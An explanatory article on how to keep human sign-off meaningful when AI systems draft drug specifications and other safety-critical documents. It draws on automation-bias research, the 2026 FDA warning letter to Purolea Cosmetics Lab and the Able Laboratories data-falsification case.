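# Keeping human review meaningful when AI systems draft safety-critical specifications

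## What a review signature is meant to prove

Drug makers, hospitals, airlines and nuclear operators depend on documents that set out what to make, how to make it and why the result is safe. Before such a document takes effect, someone other than the author usually reviews and signs it. The signature is meant to show that a competent person read the document, looked for errors and accepts what it contains. AI systems now write some of these documents. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to a firm that had failed to review drug specifications written by AI. People still sign AI-drafted documents, but the approval record looks the same whether the signer scrutinised the draft or rubber-stamped it, that is, approved it without that scrutiny.

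### Specifications, procedures and safety cases

A specification states the requirements that a product, material or system must meet. The European Medicines Agency's guideline on new drugs (EMEA, 2006) gives the fixed form of a medicine's specification: a list of tests, references to the laboratory methods for running them, and acceptance criteria, which are usually numerical limits or ranges.

Glycerin, a syrupy ingredient of many cough medicines, looks much like diethylene glycol (DEG), a poisonous industrial solvent also used in antifreeze. FDA's *Testing of Glycerin, Propylene Glycol, Maltitol Solution, Hydrogenated Starch Hydrolysate, Sorbitol Solution* (2023), a guidance document for manufacturers, describes repeated reports of fatal poisonings from liquid medicines, the most recent from early 2023. USP, the body that publishes the official US standards for drug ingredients, blames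 poor vetting of suppliers, complex supply chains and the lack of a proper identity test, with manufacturers trusting the supplier's certificate instead of testing what arrived. In October 2025 the World Health Organization issued an alert about Indian cough syrups that contained DEG. *WHO raises alert over DEG-contaminated cough syrups in India* (Eglovitch, 2025) cites the BBC's figure of at least 20 children who had died after taking them. Those deaths may not have come from a faulty specification, but they show that poisonous medicine can reach patients when no test stops it.

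A procedure sets out the steps of a job. In the US, procedures for making medicines fall under good manufacturing practice (GMP, or CGMP in the US version), the industry's legally enforced rules. Those rules, which the online edition of federal regulations publishes as eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), require cleaning procedures detailed enough to cover how workers take equipment apart and put it back together. If a procedure leaves out opening a pump, residue from one drug can end up in the next, and patients then take a substance that isn't on the label.

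A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Suppose a manufacturer argues that its hospital infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein, cannot deliver an overdose because a separate monitor would stop the motor. If the monitor and the motor's controller rely on the same flow sensor, both fail when that sensor breaks, and the patient gets the overdose the manufacturer had ruled out. A persuasive safety case makes such an error more harmful because it gives everyone who relies on it a reason to stop looking for flaws.

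### What the draft used to show

US drug rules are written on the assumption that at least two people work on a specification. One part of the company drafts it, and then the quality unit, which must approve or reject procedures, specifications and batches, reviews it. The eCFR text is more exact about the master production record, the standing recipe for a product. One person must prepare, date and sign it, and a second person must independently check, date and sign it.

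When people drafted specifications themselves, reviewers could assume the drafter had thought about the content, because it was hard to write a specification otherwise. To set a limit for an impurity, for example, a chemist had to find out how toxic the impurity was, how much of it the process left behind and how little of it the laboratory could measure. The finished line might be only ten words long, but it was evidence that somebody had done this work. A reviewer could also ask the chemist why the limit was not half as high. Drafters who didn't understand the subject well enough tended to write vaguely or give inconsistent numbers, which helped the reviewer decide what to check more closely.

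This evidence was never very good. People copied old documents and filled in templates long before language models existed, and many authors who understood their subject were still wrong. But the evidence was somewhat useful, and a fluent AI draft removes it. The prose is just as smooth whether the limit is based on toxicology data or on the general pattern of such documents, and the employee who requested the draft may not have worked through any of it.

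That employee may not notice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software for security flaws, cites recent work in which fluent AI help gave people a strong sense of understanding but the least actual learning. The reviewer can ask the AI system for its reasons, but must then check the answer too. So the reviewer may be the only person who has thought about the content, even though the paperwork lists both an author and a reviewer.

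AI drafts may well contain fewer errors than the human drafts they replace, but the organisation loses a reason, independent of the reviewer, to believe that somebody understood the document.

The drug rules allow a machine to take one of the two roles in certain jobs. When automated equipment weighs an ingredient or calculates a batch's yield, one person's check is enough, provided that the firm routinely calibrates, inspects or checks the equipment. The same applies to adding ingredients, logging equipment cleaning and carrying out the steps of a batch, but not to preparing the master production record. This distinction makes sense, whether or not the rules were written with this reason in mind, because a technician can test a scale with a known weight, while ordinary practice offers no comparable reference for testing a draft specification.

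### One record, three failures

Suppose an AI system drafts a glycerin specification with no test for diethylene glycol, and a reviewer approves it. This could have happened in at least three ways. The reviewer may never have opened the file. The reviewer may have read every line but missed the omission, either because they had never heard of the contaminant or because they reached the document at the end of a long queue. Or the reviewer may have been an experienced chemist who saw no need for the test because they believed, as the draft implied, that a supplier's certificate is enough to establish what is in the drum.

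eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), the US rules for signing such records on a computer, requires a signature to include the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. In all three versions of the story, the record contains a name, a time and the word "review".

Only the person who never opened the file was rubber-stamping. The others could truthfully swear that they had reviewed the document, so they need a different remedy. Pressure to read doesn't help someone who read the document but lacked the knowledge to assess it. More experience of the same kind would, if anything, make the chemist more confident about the certificate.

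Reviewers can also lose the ability to find errors. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), a paper on AI in diagnosis, warns that the human in the loop may become less and less able to check the system. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which clinicians had become worse at detecting tumours unaided three months after AI support was introduced, though the report says research on such effects is at an early stage.

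A reviewer can easily come to share a machine's assumptions. The reviewer may have written the prompt, or may check the draft with the same model that produced it. Reading the draft first may be enough. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards those the model suggested. A reviewer whose first understanding of a hazard comes from the draft could be swayed in the same way.

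### Automation bias

Careful readers miss a machine's errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and overlook evidence against it or things missing from it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies of the effect, distinguishes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem the aid did not flag, from commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's bad advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. In one flight-simulation study, students with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while students without one missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, yet they scored better overall.

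Both forms apply to document review. A reviewer makes an omission error by overlooking the absence of a diethylene glycol test, and a commission error by accepting an impurity limit with a misplaced decimal point. Omissions are probably the harder problem. A wrong limit is on the page, where the reviewer can compare it with a source, but to notice a missing test, the reviewer needs a list of what ought to be there, from memory or from somewhere other than the draft. Skitka's students had an easier task, because gauges they knew to be accurate were on the same screen as the aid.

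*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that if an AI model focused on one task leaves out a finding, automation bias will keep the clinician from finding it on their own. This is an inference from older research on automation, and it doesn't establish how large the effect is in document review. Bengio and colleagues note that the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

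Asking the AI system to justify each choice is an unreliable way to keep reviewers from over-relying on it. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Many safety-critical documents are not that easy to check. To check an impurity limit properly, for example, a reviewer may have to redo much of the work that should have gone into setting it.

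### Attestation, audit trails and reviewer independence

An attestation is a signed statement that a named person has reviewed a document and takes responsibility for it. It is meant to discourage people from signing documents they haven't read, by making them answerable for the contents. The signature rules in the eCFR require written policies that hold people responsible for actions taken under their electronic signatures, to deter falsification. Accountability may also make people read more carefully, and Bengio and colleagues list it among the remedies researchers have proposed for automation bias in older, non-AI systems.

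The technical controls on a signature mostly establish who signed. Someone who approves several records in one sitting might enter a user name and password for the first and only the password for the rest, so approving twenty records could take little longer than typing a password twenty times.

An audit trail is a time-stamped record, kept by the system, of who created, changed, opened or approved a document. It is another safeguard against signing a document unread, and it does not depend on the signer's word. How useful it is depends on what the system logs. The US rules require a trail of the entries and actions that create, modify or delete records. Opening a file does none of these, so a company can meet the requirement without recording whether the reviewer opened the draft before signing. A system that does log opening can show that nobody opened a document, but not whether a person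 who opened it read it.

Reviewer independence is how free a reviewer's judgement is from the author's interests, reasoning and errors. It is meant to guard against assumptions the author and reviewer share. Independence from the author's interests is the easiest to arrange, for example by giving the reviewer a different manager. Independence from the author's reasoning is harder, and may require a rule that, before seeing the draft, reviewers list the tests they expect it to include. Independence from the author's errors is the hardest to secure, because two chemists with the same training, or two copies of the same AI model, can reach the same wrong answer without conferring.

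None of this helps much when an attentive reviewer cannot find the errors. An organisation then needs to know the reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of serious errors the reviewer finds in a set of documents. Ordinary work does not reveal this rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. One way to measure it is to use planted errors, which are known errors deliberately put into review material. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar suggestion, that organisations periodically test employees or run "reliance drills" to monitor over-reliance on AI systems.

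### The question to ask of any approval record

If a review record would have looked the same without a real review, it is not evidence that one took place, however complete it is.

A record is evidence of a real review only to the extent that real reviews produce such a record more often than sham ones do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a manager believes 70% of a department's approvals follow a real review. Every approval carries a signature, so seeing one leaves the manager's estimate at 70%. Suppose also that 60% of real reviews produce a written objection to something specific in the draft, but only 5% of sham reviews do. An approval with such an objection then has a 97% chance of reflecting a real review (0.70 × 0.60 / (0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.05)). For an approval without one, the chance drops to about 50%.

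The 5% figure stays low only while a specific objection is hard to produce without reading the document. AI systems can write plausible review comments as easily as they write specifications, so such objections could lose their value as evidence once people learn that auditors look for them.

The answer also depends on which failure "no real review" refers to. A log of forty minutes spent scrolling through the glycerin specification shows that the reviewer opened the file, but it would look the same if the reviewer had been the chemist who trusted the certificate.

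## The 2026 FDA warning letter on AI-written drug specifications

FDA investigators visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, from 28 to 30 October 2025. Its products included remedies for shingles and genital herpes. The owner told the investigators that the firm used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The firm had used the agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records.

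The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, in which a manufacturer shows that its process reliably yields a product that meets the specification. When they told the owner that the law required this, she replied that she hadn't known because the AI agent had never told her. *FDA's First cGMP Enforcement Action On AI Misuse In Drug Manufacturing* (Hotha, 2026) prints her reply as a direct quotation, but the letter contains only FDA's paraphrase.

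The FDA sent the letter on 2 April 2026. By then Purolea had agreed to stop making and distributing drugs, but some of its unexpired drugs were still on the market.

### The legal reasoning

FDA gave the AI findings their own heading but based them on two general manufacturing rules. One, 21 CFR 211.22(c), makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. FDA reasoned that a firm using AI to help write such documents must review them for accuracy and compliance, and that Purolea broke the rule by not doing so.

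FDA cited 21 CFR 211.100 for the missing validation. According to BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026), this rule requires written production procedures that are designed to ensure the drug's quality, approved by the relevant departments and the quality unit, and followed by workers. That summary doesn't mention validation. The rule presumably covers it because a firm can't know whether its procedures ensure quality until it has tested the process, but someone could read the rule without realising this.

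If Purolea resumed production with the help of AI, FDA also wanted an authorised member of the quality unit to have "reviewed and cleared" anything that an AI agent produced or recommended. *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*, from the private consultancy The FDA Group, treats this condition as a broader principle than the duty to review documents. If a manager asks an AI system whether a new ingredient needs testing, the condition would cover the answer even though it is neither a procedure nor a specification.

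Even this broader condition would not have addressed the validation problem as the owner described it, because the agent had made no recommendation about validation for the quality unit to clear.

### The missing step

The only specific failure in FDA's warning letter that anyone traced to the AI agent was an omission. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Kalie Richardson, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, calling the AI drafts "completely inaccurate", but the letter does not identify a wrong number or a false statement in any of them.

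That omission was serious because it left the firm without evidence that its instructions worked. Suppose a production record tells workers to mix a cream for 20 minutes. A reviewer can check that the figure matches the procedure and that the mixer can run at the stated speed. But someone has to make trial batches and sample them in several places to find out whether 20 minutes spreads the active ingredient evenly through the tank. If the mixing is uneven, some patients get too much of the drug and others too little, even though the workers followed the record exactly.

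Checking the drafts line by line would not have exposed the missing validation. In the earlier glycerin example, the missing test belonged in the specification, so a knowledgeable reader might have noticed the gap. Evidence of validation usually sits in a separate report, so a production record can be complete without it. The reviewer has to notice that the report doesn't exist and that the months of work behind it were never done.

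In *What You're Not Told by AI—and the Consequences*, a post on the blog of the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, Hubmayr attributes the failure to automation bias, since a clean, professional procedure gives no sign of what is missing. Automation bias could well cause such failures at firms where someone reads the drafts, but Purolea is weak evidence for it because the owner said she didn't know about the requirement, which is enough to explain why she missed it.

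It is also unclear how badly the AI agent performed. FDA redacted what was probably the product's name, and the letter includes no prompts. The agent may have left out validation when asked to list the firm's legal duties, or the owner may have asked it only for documents.

Richardson noted that FDA had addressed the AI's outputs but not its inputs, and guessed that Purolea had used an ordinary commercial tool. She suggested that manufacturers ideally use a closed system, in which they know what source material the AI draws on. That could reduce errors from outdated or irrelevant sources, but somebody would still have to know that the material should cover validation.

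### What the reviewer needed to know

The reviewer did not need rare expertise. Hubmayr and Hotha both describe process validation as one of the most basic manufacturing requirements, and a trained quality employee would probably have opened the drafts already expecting to see evidence of it. But that expectation had to come from somewhere other than the AI agent.

Richardson had the impression that nobody at Purolea knew enough to recognise when the AI was wrong. If she was right, the owner could have spent a week reviewing the drafts, signed each one in good faith and still sold drugs from an unvalidated process.

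The letter's condition that the reviewer be "authorized" doesn't solve this problem, because authorisation describes a person's position in the company. Other manufacturing rules do require staff to have suitable training. In a later statement, quoted in *FDA warns against over reliance on AI pharmaceutical manufacturing*, FDA asks for an "expert" reviewer from the quality unit and warns that it will treat over-reliance on AI as a violation. An expert reviewer comes closer to what Purolea lacked, though FDA doesn't explain in the quoted passage how a firm should decide who is an expert.

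Outside the AI section of the letter, FDA recommended that Purolea hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation and check that any corrections had worked. This was FDA's most practical remedy for the lack of knowledge. A consultant could have compared the firm's documents with an independent list of what a drug manufacturer needs, and would probably have asked for the validation reports early in the audit.

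### Evidence of an adequate review

In the letter, FDA did not define an adequate review, describe the records that would demonstrate one, or explain how it had established that Purolea's review was inadequate. The owner's reply may have been enough to establish this. A competent reviewer would very probably have noticed that the firm had validated nothing, so the missing validation was strong evidence against a competent review, even if someone had signed off on the documents.

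Investigators can make that inference only when the error is obvious. If Purolea had validated its processes and had someone sign every AI draft, investigators would have had much less evidence, even if the signer had never opened the files.

DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) encourages companies to give staff clear instructions on how, when and where to document their review of AI outputs. Dechert, another law firm, calls documenting human oversight "best practice". Both treat this documentation as advisable, whereas the review itself is a legal duty.

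The article in BioPharm International contains a more detailed proposal. Before drafting, the firm would gather the approved documents that the draft should be based on. An expert would then check the draft against those sources and the process the site actually uses, and the quality unit would approve it. The firm would keep the sources, the reviewer's main checks, any changes made before approval and the version history, but not necessarily every prompt.

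A correction to the draft would probably be the best evidence among these records that someone had understood it, although a good draft may not need correcting.

The article's advice to supply source documents might have helped Purolea most. Its list includes validation reports, so a firm following the advice could have discovered that it had none. This would have worked because people who understood drug manufacturing wrote the list.

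### Whether the duty is new

Before the letter, FDA's position on AI in manufacturing was not entirely clear to outsiders. *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that speakers at a December 2025 conference wanted to know how the agency would regulate AI that companies use to develop or make a product but that isn't part of it. The following month, *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported FDA official Tina Kiang's answer that people remain responsible for decisions based on AI outputs.

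Most commentators think FDA applied an existing duty to a new way of writing documents. The law firm AGG points out in *Won't Get Fooled Again* that no provision deals specifically with AI use, so FDA has to cite the underlying manufacturing rule. Quality Digest, Hubmayr and BioPharm International take the same view.

FDA numbered three manufacturing violations in the letter. The AI heading has no number and follows the third violation, which concerns the quality unit. This structure counts against Hotha's description of AI misuse as a "stand-alone" deficiency, though Hotha agrees that the standard is not new. FDA could have made much the same finding if a temporary worker had drafted the specifications and nobody competent had reviewed them.

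The condition on resuming production was more plausibly new, since it covers an AI system's recommendations as well as its documents. But FDA addressed it to one firm, and a warning letter cannot amend the regulations.

DLA Piper goes further and links the letter to a principle that companies must validate AI tools used for regulated work, relying on draft guidance FDA issued in January 2025. But FDA did not tell Purolea to validate its AI agent, and the BioPharm International article notes that the draft guidance does not cover manufacturing documents and is not for implementation. Testing a drafting tool before relying on it is sensible, but the letter is weak support for a legal duty to do so.

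The kind of AI use that attracted FDA's attention did change. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) explains that earlier AI-related warning letters were about whether an AI product counted as a medical device. Purolea's was the first about a company using AI as a compliance tool, and Morgan Lewis concludes that relying on AI is no defence. The consultant Dean Cirotta argues in *Associate Member Spotlight*, on the website of the dietary supplement trade body CRN, that supplement makers have the same duty to review AI-written documents under the manufacturing rules for supplements.

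The duty also matters when a company hires someone else to make or test its drugs, because FDA holds the company responsible for the drugs' quality regardless of the contract. Hotha therefore advises companies to require contractors to disclose their use of AI. Otherwise, a quality unit could approve a specification believing that a contractor's chemist had worked out the limits when an AI system had actually written them.

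### How far the case applies to other firms

Purolea also had problems that an AI drafting tool could not have caused. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the facility, and a loading door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The firm released products without testing them for microbes and relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable. It also failed to test high-risk ingredients for a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings around the world. FDA redacted the contaminant's name, but the description fits diethylene glycol.

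A firm in this condition might well have skipped validation even without AI. It also worked in a part of the industry that FDA had been scrutinising for more than a decade, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). The case is therefore weak evidence of how well a competent quality unit reviews AI drafts. Trained staff would be unlikely to forget validation altogether, and the errors they missed would probably be much harder to see.

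Other FDA documents that mention AI have a similar limitation. *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026), by the consultancy Global Key Solutions, reports that an April 2026 search of FDA warning letters and inspection reports for the term "artificial intelligence" found five documents. In each, the AI reference was one of eight or nine observations and appeared alongside more serious, better-established violations.

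As of early December 2026, Purolea's appears to be the only FDA warning letter that cites a company for AI-written manufacturing documents. Since that letter, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) has published several round-ups of warning letters. None mentions AI-written documents, although a short summary could leave out a passing reference. The problems they describe include poor testing and record-keeping (*FDA warns three drugmakers for GMP issues*), inadequate investigations of failures (*Warning letters target OOS investigations, testing violations*), and doubts about sterility (*FDA warning letters raise concerns about CGMP, GLP violations*).

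The lack of further letters is weak evidence that other companies are reviewing their AI drafts properly. Purolea's letter came five months after the inspection, so FDA may not yet have issued letters about more recent inspections. FDA also learned of Purolea's AI use from the owner. If a company doesn't volunteer that information and all its approvals are signed, an investigator may have no reason to ask whether AI wrote the documents.

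## Able Laboratories and the rules on trustworthy manufacturing records

Investigators who doubt a signed record usually need a second record of the same work to compare it with. The standard example is Able Laboratories, a New Jersey generic drug maker that collapsed in 2005. For years its laboratory replaced failing test results with passing ones. The signed paper records satisfied the company's reviewers and FDA inspectors, but the failing results were still in the laboratory's computer system.

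The case also changed what FDA expects a reviewer to look at. Much of the current practice on data integrity goes back to it. Data integrity is the requirement that records be complete, accurate, attributable to a person and made at the time of the work.

### How Able turned failures into passes

Able's annual sales rose from about $54 million in 2002 to over $103 million in 2004, according to a complaint by the US stock-market regulator against the company's former head of quality (SEC, 2007). The company attributed the growth mainly to newly approved products, and each approval depended on laboratory data. In *Able Laboratories Fraud Case*, the laboratory consultant McDowall (2025) sums up management's approach as "each batch will pass" or you lose your job.

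Much of the testing used liquid chromatography, which separates a dissolved sample into its ingredients and records a peak for each one. Software calculates the amount of drug from the size of the peak, the weight of the sample and a processing method, a set of instructions for measuring the peak. An analyst who enters a false weight or changes the processing method can therefore get a different result for the same tablet.

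After an inspection that ran from 2 May to 1 July, FDA (2005) reported that Able's analysts and supervisors had done both, and had also swapped sample vials and cut and pasted printed charts. In one test, tablets of the heart drug atenolol had to release at least 85% of the drug. One tablet released 30.9%, but Able reported 102.8%. A sample of a painkiller mixture from one part of the blender contained 238.5% of the intended amount of an ingredient, but Able reported 103.2%. If tablets were made from that part of the mixture, patients could have received more than twice the intended dose.

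### Why the second person missed it

US rules already required a second person to check laboratory work. Under 21 CFR 211.194(a)(8), that person signs to confirm having checked the original records for errors, gaps and departures from established standards. FDA's findings suggest roughly how a failing result got past this check:

1. An analyst tested a sample and it failed. The computer system stored the result.
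2. The analyst changed the weight or the processing method, or tested again, until the result passed. The system stored those results too.
3. The analyst put the passing result in the paper record and left out the failure. For one painkiller, someone pasted new headers onto the charts so that the tests would appear to the reviewer to be in sequence.
4. The second person checked the paper, which was consistent, and signed it.
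5. The quality unit released the batch without looking at the electronic data or the audit trail.

An honest reviewer could have done the fourth step carefully and found nothing wrong. Reading the paper more closely would not have helped much, because the analyst had chosen what to put in it.

But many of the people responsible for checking were dishonest. The US Department of Justice charged that a supervisor, Dilip Patel, acting on instructions from Shashikant Shah, the head of quality, had told a chemist to falsify results for an attention-deficit drug. The department also charged that Jose Concepcion had falsified data on a painkiller in December 2001. Four months later, Able promoted him to supervisor, a job that included making sure chemists logged and investigated failing results.

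Shah, Concepcion and two other supervisory chemists pleaded guilty in March 2007, according to SEC's *Shashikant C. Shah* (2007). By August, six former members of the quality control department had pleaded guilty. Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007) quotes their plea agreements, which describe a "secret project" to forge laboratory notebooks, directed from the top of the company. In its order *Shashikant Shah* (2012), FDA barred Shah from the industry for five years, finding that he had supervised false notebook entries for a lithium drug the agency approved in 2003.

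A different person did provide the second signature, but the chemists and their supervisors all worked under Shah, who made $909,000 from selling company shares while he knew about the falsified tests. It isn't clear how many false results got through because reviewers saw only selected paperwork and how many because reviewers were part of the scheme. The first explanation matters more for AI drafts because it can apply even when the reviewers are honest.

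### What exposed it

According to LCGC Europe's *How Able Are You?* (2007), an earlier article by McDowall, an employee alerted FDA. But Able credited an internal review in its press release of 19 May 2005, and in Able Laboratories' *Original Disclosure Statement* (2006), written for its creditors, the company said it had voluntarily reported its concerns to FDA. Both accounts could be partly true, but the timing fits the employee's tip better, because FDA's investigators had arrived on 2 May and Able was still announcing a 43% rise in sales three days later.

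McDowall writes that the computer system's audit trail had been on since installation and that nobody could turn it off. The system also saved each recalculated result under its own identifier instead of overwriting the previous one. Investigators could therefore compare the paper record with the sequence of results in the system and see which ones Able had left out.

This evidence had existed throughout, yet Able had passed several earlier FDA inspections. McDowall attributes this to inspectors looking at paper records that seemed adequate. An audit trail deters very little if nobody reads it, and at Able the people most clearly responsible for reading it were among those with the most to hide.

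The investigators also had physical evidence from a 2001 batch. In the batch record, someone had crossed out a mistaken range for tablet thickness and written in the correct one. A separate data sheet from the research department listed 60 tablets with thicknesses in the mistaken range. But in June 2005, when testers measured tablets Able still had from the batch, their thicknesses were in the correct range. FDA concluded only that it had no assurance that such results were accurate, but it looks as though someone wrote down what the specification led them to expect. If so, the recorded measurements made a wrong specification appear correct.

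Able recalled all 3,184 batches of its drugs and filed for bankruptcy in July 2005.

### Signatures that other evidence contradicted

In 2013 the US arm of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to felony charges over adulterated drugs and false statements to FDA. The false statements concerned the dates of stability tests, which show whether a drug keeps its quality until it expires. In an earlier warning letter about Ranbaxy's Batamandi plant, FDA listed 14 cleaning records with the initials or signatures of employees who had supposedly verified the work. The plant's security log, which recorded everyone who entered or left, did not show those employees on site.

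Ranbaxy had also accepted a court-supervised settlement in 2012. According to McDowall, the company had to appoint a data integrity officer, who interviewed current and former staff to find out who had falsified data. The records alone were evidently not enough to identify those responsible.

Backdating is hard to prove unless the false date is impossible. RAPS reported an older case in which an analyst and a reviewer both dated a worksheet 29 July 2011. The quality department did not issue the blank form until 31 July, and the analyst admitted backdating it. If they had chosen 1 August instead, the signatures would have looked normal.

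In recent cases investigators have often relied on admissions. Aspen Biopharma, an Indian maker of drug ingredients, admitted on its own letterhead that it had backdated a laboratory document, according to *FDA finds data integrity problems in recent warning letters* (Eglovitch, 2025). In a letter to another Indian firm, Tyche Industries, FDA (2025) said three managers had admitted helping to prepare a backdated calculation sheet that the firm gave to the investigator. Two of the three worked in quality assurance and quality control. Tyche's management also told FDA that two operators had admitted inventing temperatures for a batch in a drying oven that was not switched on. The batch later failed its test for leftover solvent.

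A signature made in advance is easier to prove, because the form is signed but the work hasn't been done. ECA Academy's *FDA Warning Letter* (2026) describes pre-signed maintenance records and backdated data at Tentamus India, a contract testing laboratory. An investigator also found two garbage bags of torn laboratory records. According to the FDA's letter (2026), the official record of one study contained only handwritten values, while the original data were in the bags.

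At another firm, Ava Inc, FDA (2026) found deleted test sequences in a computer's recycle bin. The analysts there had administrator rights, so they could change and delete data. Able's analysts could hide a failing result from a reviewer but could not delete it from the system.

Most of these signatures were false statements about who did something or when, and investigators exposed them through an admission or a record the signer did not control. The closest case to rubber-stamping is in RAPS's *FDA warns firm in India for falsified logbooks*. FDA found that a quality unit had signed off on records without verifying that the data were consistent and accurate. The evidence seems to have been the inaccuracies that remained after the unit signed.

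### What the rules ask for

Regulators expect records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, abbreviated as ALCOA. An extended version, ALCOA+, adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. The backdated worksheet was not contemporaneous, and Able's paper records were neither complete nor accurate. McDowall recommends the World Health Organization's 2016 guidance as the best regulatory explanation of these principles.

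ALCOA is a summary, and the legal duties are in the regulations. Three of them matter most here.

- **21 CFR 211.194(a)(8)** requires the second-person review of original laboratory records. US manufacturing rules do not mention audit trails, but McDowall explains that, starting with Able, FDA has read this provision to cover electronic records and the relevant audit trail entries.
- **21 CFR 211.186** is the two-person rule for master production records, under which one person prepares the record and another independently checks it. The firm must also have a written procedure for preparing these records, and follow it.
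- **21 CFR Part 11** covers electronic records and signatures. FDA issued it in 1997 as drug companies came to rely on computers, as Rx-360's *Data Governance and Data Integrity Warning Letters 2017* (2018) recounts. The audit trail it requires must keep earlier entries readable after a change, and its examples of what a signature can mean include authorship and responsibility as well as review and approval.

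In its 2018 questions and answers on data integrity, FDA expects the people who review a record to also review the audit trail of changes to its data, which it compares to looking at crossings-out on paper. The UK regulator's 2018 guidance lets a firm use a risk assessment to decide which audit trails need routine review, so a reviewer does not have to go through every system event. PI 041, a 2021 guide from PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, treats audit trail review as part of approving a record. It also says firms should have a procedure for how a second person checks data and records the check.

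These texts all predate the use of language models to draft specifications, so applying them to an AI draft takes some interpretation.

### Who prepared the draft

Section 211.186 requires a person's signature, so an AI system cannot be the preparer. The obvious preparer is the employee who asked for the draft and signs it. The rule allows this because it does not define "prepare" or require the preparer to have composed the text. People who copied an old record and changed the product name have presumably signed as preparers for decades.

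But the rule is valuable because two people work on the content. An employee who gives an AI system a short instruction and then reads the result is doing something closer to a first review, so the second person is checking a reviewer's work.

Part 11 offers a partial remedy because it requires a signature to have a stated meaning. A firm could have the employee sign for "responsibility" instead of "authorship" and state elsewhere in the record that an AI system wrote the first version. The rule doesn't clearly require this, but doing so would at least warn the second person not to assume that somebody had worked out each limit.

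The word "independently" also needs interpreting. The text does not forbid the second person from simply asking the model that wrote a draft whether the draft is correct, but it is hard to call such a check independent in any useful sense.

### Which version is the original

The UK regulator's 2018 guidance defines an original record as the first capture of information, plus anything else needed to reconstruct the activity. This is fairly clear for a laboratory test, because the first result from the atenolol tablet was a fact about that tablet and no later version could replace it.

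An AI system's first output is a proposal rather than a fact about the drug, so a firm that deletes it loses no information about its tablets. On a narrow reading of the rules, the approved text is the record and everything before it can be discarded, as a chemist's rough notes might have been.

Keeping the first output is still useful because comparing it with the approved text shows what people changed. The outputs the employee rejected can matter even more. Able's analysts repeated their calculations until one passed, and an employee can just as easily repeat a prompt until the AI system generates a convenient limit. If the firm keeps only the last output, the reviewer cannot tell that there were others.

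The source documents have the strongest claim to being original because a reviewer can check the draft against them. In the literature on Able, for example, McDowall's 2025 article gives the atenolol limit as 90%, whereas FDA's own report and McDowall's 2007 article give 85%. An AI system could copy the 2025 article perfectly and still produce the wrong limit. A reviewer would need to know which document the number came from and then check it against a better one.

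The prompt and the model version are more like what FDA's guidance calls metadata, the context that makes data understandable. They are worth saving when the draft is written, because they may be impossible to recreate later. LCGC Europe points out that if Able's system had stored only final results, inspectors would have had to rebuild each processing method and rerun the data. That would have been laborious but possible. But a language model can give a different answer to the same prompt, and its developer may withdraw the version that wrote the draft.

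### One specification from prompt to approval

Suppose a firm needs a dissolution limit for a new heart tablet. A chemist gives an AI system the firm's development report and the specification for an older tablet, and asks for a draft. The first output requires 85% of the drug to dissolve in 30 minutes, a limit that some of the firm's trial tablets had failed. The chemist asks again and gets 75% in 45 minutes, which all of them had met. The chemist pastes this version into the firm's document system, corrects a reference and signs as preparer. A second chemist checks it and signs, and the quality unit approves it.

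A master production record must include specifications, so the two-person rule applies once this limit is added to that record. The table separates what the US rules require at each step from what a firm would have to infer from the principles behind them.

| Step | What the rules require | What a firm would have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the draft | A written procedure for preparing master records | The procedure covers AI drafting, and the firm keeps the prompt, the chemist's name and the time |
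| Choosing sources | Scientifically sound specifications | The firm keeps the exact versions of both documents |
| Generating the text | Nothing specific | The firm notes the model version and keeps both outputs |
| Pasting and editing | An audit trail that preserves earlier entries | The trail starts with the first output, before the pasted text |
| Signing as preparer | One person's signature and date, with its meaning if electronic | The chemist can explain why 75% is enough |
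| Second check | Another person's independent check, signature and date | The checker sees the rejected output and notes which sources they consulted |
| Approval | Approval by the quality unit | The approver reviews the AI history along with the audit trail |

A firm could meet every requirement in the middle column and still discard the 85% output. Its document system would show one draft, one correction and the right signatures, all genuine. The chemist may have had a sound reason to prefer the second limit, but nobody reading the record would know that the chemist had chosen between two limits.

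McDowall's 2007 article warned about a similar gap at Able, between electronic data and the signed paper produced from it. The article advised laboratories to protect the paper, the electronic record and the link between the two. With AI drafts, that link is often weakest when somebody copies text out of a chat window, because the document system then records that person as the creator.

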